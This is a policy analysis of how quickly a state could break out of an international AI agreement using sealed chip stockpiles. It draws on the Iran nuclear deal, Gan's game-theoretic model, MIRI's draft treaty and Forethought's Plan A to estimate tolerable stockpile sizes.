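Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, enriching enough for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, and each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges did a little under one unit a year. The 2015 deal left 5,060 of them enriching uranium, so a bomb's worth would have taken slightly more than a year. The negotiators had aimed for at least a year. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and a large stock of partly enriched uranium, and the American government estimated its breakout time at two to three months.

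Iran kept most of its surplus centrifuges in storage at its Natanz site, where international inspectors monitored them continuously. These stored centrifuges are probably the closest precedent for a sealed chip stockpile. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran gradually installed more and better centrifuges, and its breakout time fell to a few weeks or less.

The calculation for chips has the same form. The set-up time is the dead time plus half the ramp, and the remaining time is the target compute divided by monthly output. Retained model weights are like partly enriched uranium, in that some of the work is already done. Uranium enriched for power stations has already had more than half the work a bomb requires, which is why the deal also capped Iran's stock of it.

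However, the uranium needed for a bomb is roughly fixed, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve. Suppose an agreement copies the Iran deal and allows each party 50,000 sealed chips, which would take 12 months to match Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the same chips would need 5.3 months to reach the same capability one year into the agreement, and 3.1 months two years in. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, they would need 8.7 and 6.4 months.

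A model halfway to a dangerous level can help its developers with the remaining research, whereas half a bomb's worth of uranium doesn't speed up the enrichment of the rest. Nobody knows how much compute training a dangerous model would take, while physicists do know the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

### How much time other governments would need

Finke recommends that a state withdrawing lawfully from an AI agreement give four months' notice. The figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train at the agreement's limit and starts to build a data centre. Members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it, and four months is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. This notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements.

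Requiring four months' notice of withdrawal could help other governments respond if a state left the agreement lawfully, but a state that broke out would give no notice. A state leaving lawfully could also use those months to prepare. If its chips were sealed in place and it had everything ready, a million of them could reach 5e26 FLOP a month and a half after it opened the stockpile, compared with 2.4 months in the reference case.

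A September 2026 proposal calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. Its author wants to be confident that the true time is at least one year, because governments act slowly and many organisations hold top-level meetings only once a year. If the estimate were three times too high, an agreement that aimed for three years would still leave one year, but aiming for one would leave only four months. The author thinks existing models are already so close to automating AI research that the parties would have to destroy the weights of the strongest ones to get this much time.

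The table shows the critical stockpile for each window, assuming the reference delays. An agreement would have to keep each party's sealed chips below these numbers.

| Response window | To match Grok 4 (5e26 FLOP) | Illustrative dangerous level (1e28 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 250,000 | 5 million |
| 6 months | 125,000 | 2.5 million |
| 12 months | 50,000 | 1 million |
| 24 months | 23,000 | 450,000 |
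| 36 months | 15,000 | 290,000 |

The two targets differ by a factor of 20, which changes the tolerable stockpile slightly more than going from the shortest response window to the longest. A government that could respond in four months and was concerned only about a model trained with 1e28 FLOP could tolerate 5 million chips, whereas one that needed three years and was concerned about a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 could tolerate 15,000.

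The stockpile limits for long breakout times are also too high if research continues after the breakout. A state with three years could spend the first two improving its methods and train only in the last 11 months. If efficiency triples every year, about 4,600 chips, rather than 15,000, would then be enough to match Grok 4 within 36 months. A breakout time of two or three years therefore probably requires a mostly effective ban on efficiency research.

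### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how the time to respond changes during a pause. In the model, two countries stop improving their AI when one is six months ahead. The model calculates how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which is called diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. It accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first but slows as the gap narrows, so catching up with a halted leader takes 12 months instead of six.

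Gan assumes that both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute makes it only twice as fast. But a follower that starts later has more compute, so it still catches up sooner. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, although neither country's AI has improved in the meantime.

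The model then asks when both countries would choose to keep the agreement. Each values mutual restraint at 2.5, a breakout that nobody answers at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. If inspectors discover violations at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they catch a secret programme within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

A country caught in time gets only the value of an open race. A successful breakout gains 2.2 over a race, while restraint gains 1.5. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if m, the monthly discovery rate, is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w, where w is the window in months. No country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from restraint, which limits m to 0.0556 discoveries a month at the assumed price. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9,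 and from then on the agreement is no longer worthwhile for both sides.

The falling catch-up time is more useful than that date, which depends heavily on invented inputs. The payoffs come from the values placed on survival and control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. Halving the cost of inspections moves the date to month 31.8, while doubling that cost means the agreement never works. Even when the deterrent is just strong enough, a secret programme would still escape detection 68% of the time. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. But in Gan's own calibration, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still loses the longer race, because the leader restarts when the pause ends and reaches the final milestone first.

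### What sealing the chips changes in the model

In Gan's model, when the agreement stops being worthwhile depends on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, this would happen at month 10.9. Sealing the surplus chips and halting production would stop this growth, but better algorithms could have much the same effect as more compute. The next table uses Gan's equation for the follower but holds the number of chips constant and treats a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency as a threefold gain in compute, so its lower three rows are rough.

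| What grows during the pause | Catch-up time at start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Falls below 6.89 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, fourfold a year (Gan) | 12 months | 8.6 | 5.7 | month 18.9 |
| Efficiency, threefold a year | 12.5 months | 9.6 | 7.0 | about month 25 |
| Efficiency, 1.5-fold a year | 14 months | 12.7 | 11.4 | after about 6 years |
| Nothing | 15 months | 15 | 15 | never |

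With efficiency tripling every year, freezing the number of chips extends the agreement by only about six months. Freezing the number of chips and also slowing efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year would extend it by more than four years.

A sealed store would also help with detection. Gan's follower advances in secret, and much of the agreement's cost goes on detecting this. A state that removed a million chips from a monitored store would be detected almost at once, so the other side would need only enough time to act. But if the other side's chips were also in storage, it would face the same dead time and ramp when it restarted. These delays would cancel out if both countries could restart equally quickly, but a country whose chips were in a warehouse could fall months behind one whose chips were still in their racks.

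### The draft treaty's limits

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lets anyone keep up to 16 H100e unmonitored. At the reference rate, 16 H100e would need about five years to reach the treaty's cap of 1e24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. A million seized chips running at full rate would reach the cap in 43 minutes.

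The draft sets a stricter cap of 1e23 FLOP on further training of models that exist when the agreement takes effect. Sixteen chips would reach it in about six months at the reference rate, or two and a half months at the draft's. This cap might be the easier one to break in secret, since anyone can download strong open-weight models.

For large clusters, the draft relies mainly on monitoring. Within 120 days, each country must move these clusters into declared sites and hand over a register of them, which it updates at least every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. If inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The draft would therefore create sealed stockpiles whenever monitoring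 was inadequate, but it sets no limit on their size. It does let the United States and China, which would initially run the agreement together, cap annual chip production to prevent a rapid breakout.

Chips switched off in working data centres are the quickest to restart. Assuming two weeks of dead time and a one-month ramp, the United States could reach 1e28 FLOP in 1.7 months if it had stored about 14 million H100e this way, the estimated American stock at the end of 2025. China would take six months with its 2 million. A government that needed a year to respond could not tolerate either stockpile.

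Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some readers will find this breakout time too short. If the parties decommissioned the chips and the supply chain, they say, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. They still prefer to keep the chips because existing AI is useful, and they expect that inspections and a strong will to enforce the agreement would be enough. Gathering the chips at known sites would also make them easier to disable. Safety after a breakout under the draft agreement therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly other governments act.

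Better algorithms would also weaken the 16-chip limit. If efficiency tripled every year, the time 16 chips need to match what 1e24 FLOP could achieve at the start would fall from five years to 21 months after one year and 7 months after two. Keeping it at five years would mean lowering the limit to five chips and then to fewer than two. Some people already consider 16 too strict, because 16 chips would take about 2,600 years to match Grok 4 with today's methods. One commenter suggested 64 chips, which allows for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, or about two years of progress at threefold a year.

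### Plan A's cold storage

In Plan A, countries keep some chips in cold storage. Rivals would leave these chips alone even if they destroyed the new data centres. Forethought puts the shares at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else, the same as before the deal.

The stockpile's total size is less clear. Forethought says it would match countries' levels before the deal, and its scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, the year of the agreement. But one of the plan's authors describes a smaller, less threatening amount in roughly the pre-deal proportions. The table therefore covers a wide range of sizes. Its middle row is roughly the number of chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

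| Total in cold storage (H100e) | United States, FLOP per month | China | Others combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8e26 | 8e25 | 1.2e26 |
| 20 million | 1.6e28 | 1.6e27 | 2.4e27 |
| 200 million | 1.6e29 | 1.6e28 | 2.4e28 |

At the top of the range, even China's 8% share could perform more than 1e28 FLOP in a month at full rate. To keep every country at least 12 months away from 1e28 FLOP, the American share could be no larger than 1 million H100e. The whole stockpile could then hold about 1.25 million H100e, including China's 100,000.

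In a large stockpile, installation speed would matter more than each country's share. Suppose the stockpile holds 20 million chips and each country can bring 500,000 a month into service after a one-month delay. The United States, with 16 million chips, would reach 1e28 FLOP in 7.3 months, and China, with 1.6 million, in 8.9 months. Ten times as many chips would put the United States only about seven weeks ahead, so at this size an agreement would achieve more by limiting the number of empty data center halls than by adjusting the shares.

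How the stockpile is split also affects whether China would carry out its threat to destroy American data centres. By 2040 in Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. If each destroyed the other's data centres, both would fall back on their cold storage and the American advantage would grow from about 2:1 to 10:1, which Forethought counts among the reasons China might hesitate. A more equal split of the stockpile would make the threat more believable, but the United States would have to give up its old lead.

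One of the people who wrote the plan has also suggested filling part of the store with specialised chips with a safer model's weights built in. These chips could run that model but couldn't train a new one, so they wouldn't count towards the critical stockpile. If enough of the stored chips were of this kind, a country could keep useful AI services in reserve without being close to breakout.

### Lowering the limit on a schedule

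If algorithms keep improving, an agreement could respond by lowering its stockpile limit at the same rate. The table starts from a million chips, which is the critical stockpile for reaching 1e28 FLOP within a 12-month window.

| Years after sealing | Efficiency grows 1.2-fold a year | 1.5-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 | 830,000 | 670,000 | 330,000 |
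| 3 | 580,000 | 300,000 | 37,000 |
| 5 | 400,000 | 130,000 | 4,100 |
| 10 | 160,000 | 17,000 | 17 |

Each limit must stay safe until the next reduction. If the parties lowered it once a year and expected threefold gains, they would have to start at 330,000 chips, the critical number at the end of the first year. They should also plan for the agreement to fail years after signing, when a limit that was safe at signing could be far too high. The same Plan A author cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within its first ten years.

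A schedule based on the wrong rate of efficiency gains could fail quickly. If the parties planned for efficiency to grow 1.5-fold each year but it tripled each year instead, they would still allow 300,000 chips after three years, when the critical number would have fallen to 37,000. A state that broke out then would reach the dangerous capability in 3.3 months instead of 12.

The parties would therefore need to keep measuring progress. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would watch medium-sized training runs and test the resulting models, which would show whether a given amount of compute was producing stronger AI than before. Inspectors would miss methods that a state kept secret, so the stockpile limit should probably fall somewhat faster than the measurements suggest.

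Who can block a reduction also matters. In the draft, the head of the technical body can immediately tighten the caps on training and cluster size in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A similar rule for sealed chips would let either country keep a dangerous stockpile by withholding approval. The parties could avoid this by writing the reductions into the treaty and requiring both countries' consent to suspend them.

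Lowering the limit would mean destroying chips, or moving them into monitored use if inspectors could verify that use well enough. If the limit fell threefold a year, two-thirds of the stockpile would have to be removed in the first year. Owners might object less to this than to giving up chips at the start of the agreement, because they could give up their oldest chips first and keep the rest in case the agreement ended early.

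A declining limit eventually becomes too small for inspectors to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find and that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They consider it unclear how hard it would be to find those with 1,000. If 1,000 chips is the lowest enforceable limit, the schedule above lasts a little over six years if the limit falls threefold a year, and about 38 years if it falls 1.2-fold. A schedule starting from 50,000 chips, the critical number for matching Grok 4 in a year, lasts about three and a half years at the faster rate and 21 years at the slower one.

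Hidden chips could make the later reductions pointless even sooner. One estimate for Plan A is that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If the world has 200 million H100e, that is one million, as many as in the whole reference stockpile. Once a country might have that many hidden chips, cutting its sealed stock from 30,000 to 10,000 would hardly change what it could do.

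### Storing chips far from power

Separating chips from working data centres lengthens the dead time and the ramp, so an agreement can allow more of them. The benefit depends on the response window. For a target of 5e26 FLOP, the build times described earlier give these critical stockpiles:

| Storage | 6-month window | 12-month window | 24-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 125,000 | 50,000 | 23,000 |
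| Warehouse, powered shells ready | 250,000 | 63,000 | 25,000 |
| Warehouse, new site needed | no limit | 170,000 | 33,000 |

In the last row, no number of chips is enough within six months because the first chips don't start running until then. With a two-year window, the same arrangement raises the limit by less than half. Storing chips far from power is therefore most useful to governments that can act within a few months but not within weeks.

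Better algorithms gradually cancel this gain too. With a 12-month window, the need for a new site makes the critical stockpile 3.3 times as large, and algorithms improving threefold a year would cancel that in about 13 months. The gain could also disappear while the chips stayed sealed, if a state built a suitable data centre for some other purpose.

An agreement could slow a breakout by sealing the network equipment in a separate place from the chips, perhaps in another country. The draft treaty already counts networking, power and cooling equipment as AI hardware. A state that seized the chips would then need millions of cables and thousands of switches to run them as one cluster. This seems cheaper than moving the chips abroad, though a state with its own electronics industry could make replacement equipment in advance.

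### Whether equal holdings would help

If one country has far more sealed chips than another, the weaker one may fear a breakout that it could never answer. Equal holdings look fairer, but they don't remove the advantage of moving first. Once two equal stockpiles are both running at full rate, the state that started earlier stays ahead by

lead = monthly output × delay before the other side starts

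If each side has a million chips and one starts training a month before the other, its lead is 1e27 FLOP, about the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra. With 100,000 chips each, the lead is 1e26 FLOP. Small stockpiles and quick responses reduce the advantage of moving first, but equal stockpiles alone do not.

With unequal holdings, only the stronger side gains much by breaking out. Suppose the United States has 800,000 chips and China 80,000. If China broke out a month before the United States responded, the United States would overtake it in total compute about two and a half months after the breakout. China would have accumulated only about 4e25 FLOP by then. But if the United States broke out first, China could never catch up with its own stockpile, so it would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or force. China might therefore refuse to sign such an agreement.

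Gan finds that a follower six months behind in capability catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which at the assumed cost is more than the agreement is worth to either country. This counts against equalising by giving the weaker side more chips. Cutting the leader's holdings to the follower's level would also make the two sides equal, but would keep the longer catch-up time. Under Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, that time is about 11 months if the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute before the cut.

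The model's results are also a reason not to make the agreement too favourable to the stronger side. If the leader expected 55% of the control after an open race instead of 50%, the agreement would stop being worthwhile at month 10.8 rather than 18.9, because the follower would have less to gain from keeping it. A treaty could compensate the follower in other ways, such as guaranteed access to AI services, without giving it more chips to seize.

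Forethought also objects to raising China's share because Plan A brings China close to the American level of compute and publishes the algorithms. If the deal failed without the data centres being destroyed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race that followed. Davidson considers a Chinese win dire because it could put the whole world under one dictator, though he still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger from AI more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship. Chinese negotiators could similarly object to a permanent American lead. Both sides might find it easier to agree on low, equal limits for sealed chips than on who should hold most of a large stockpile.
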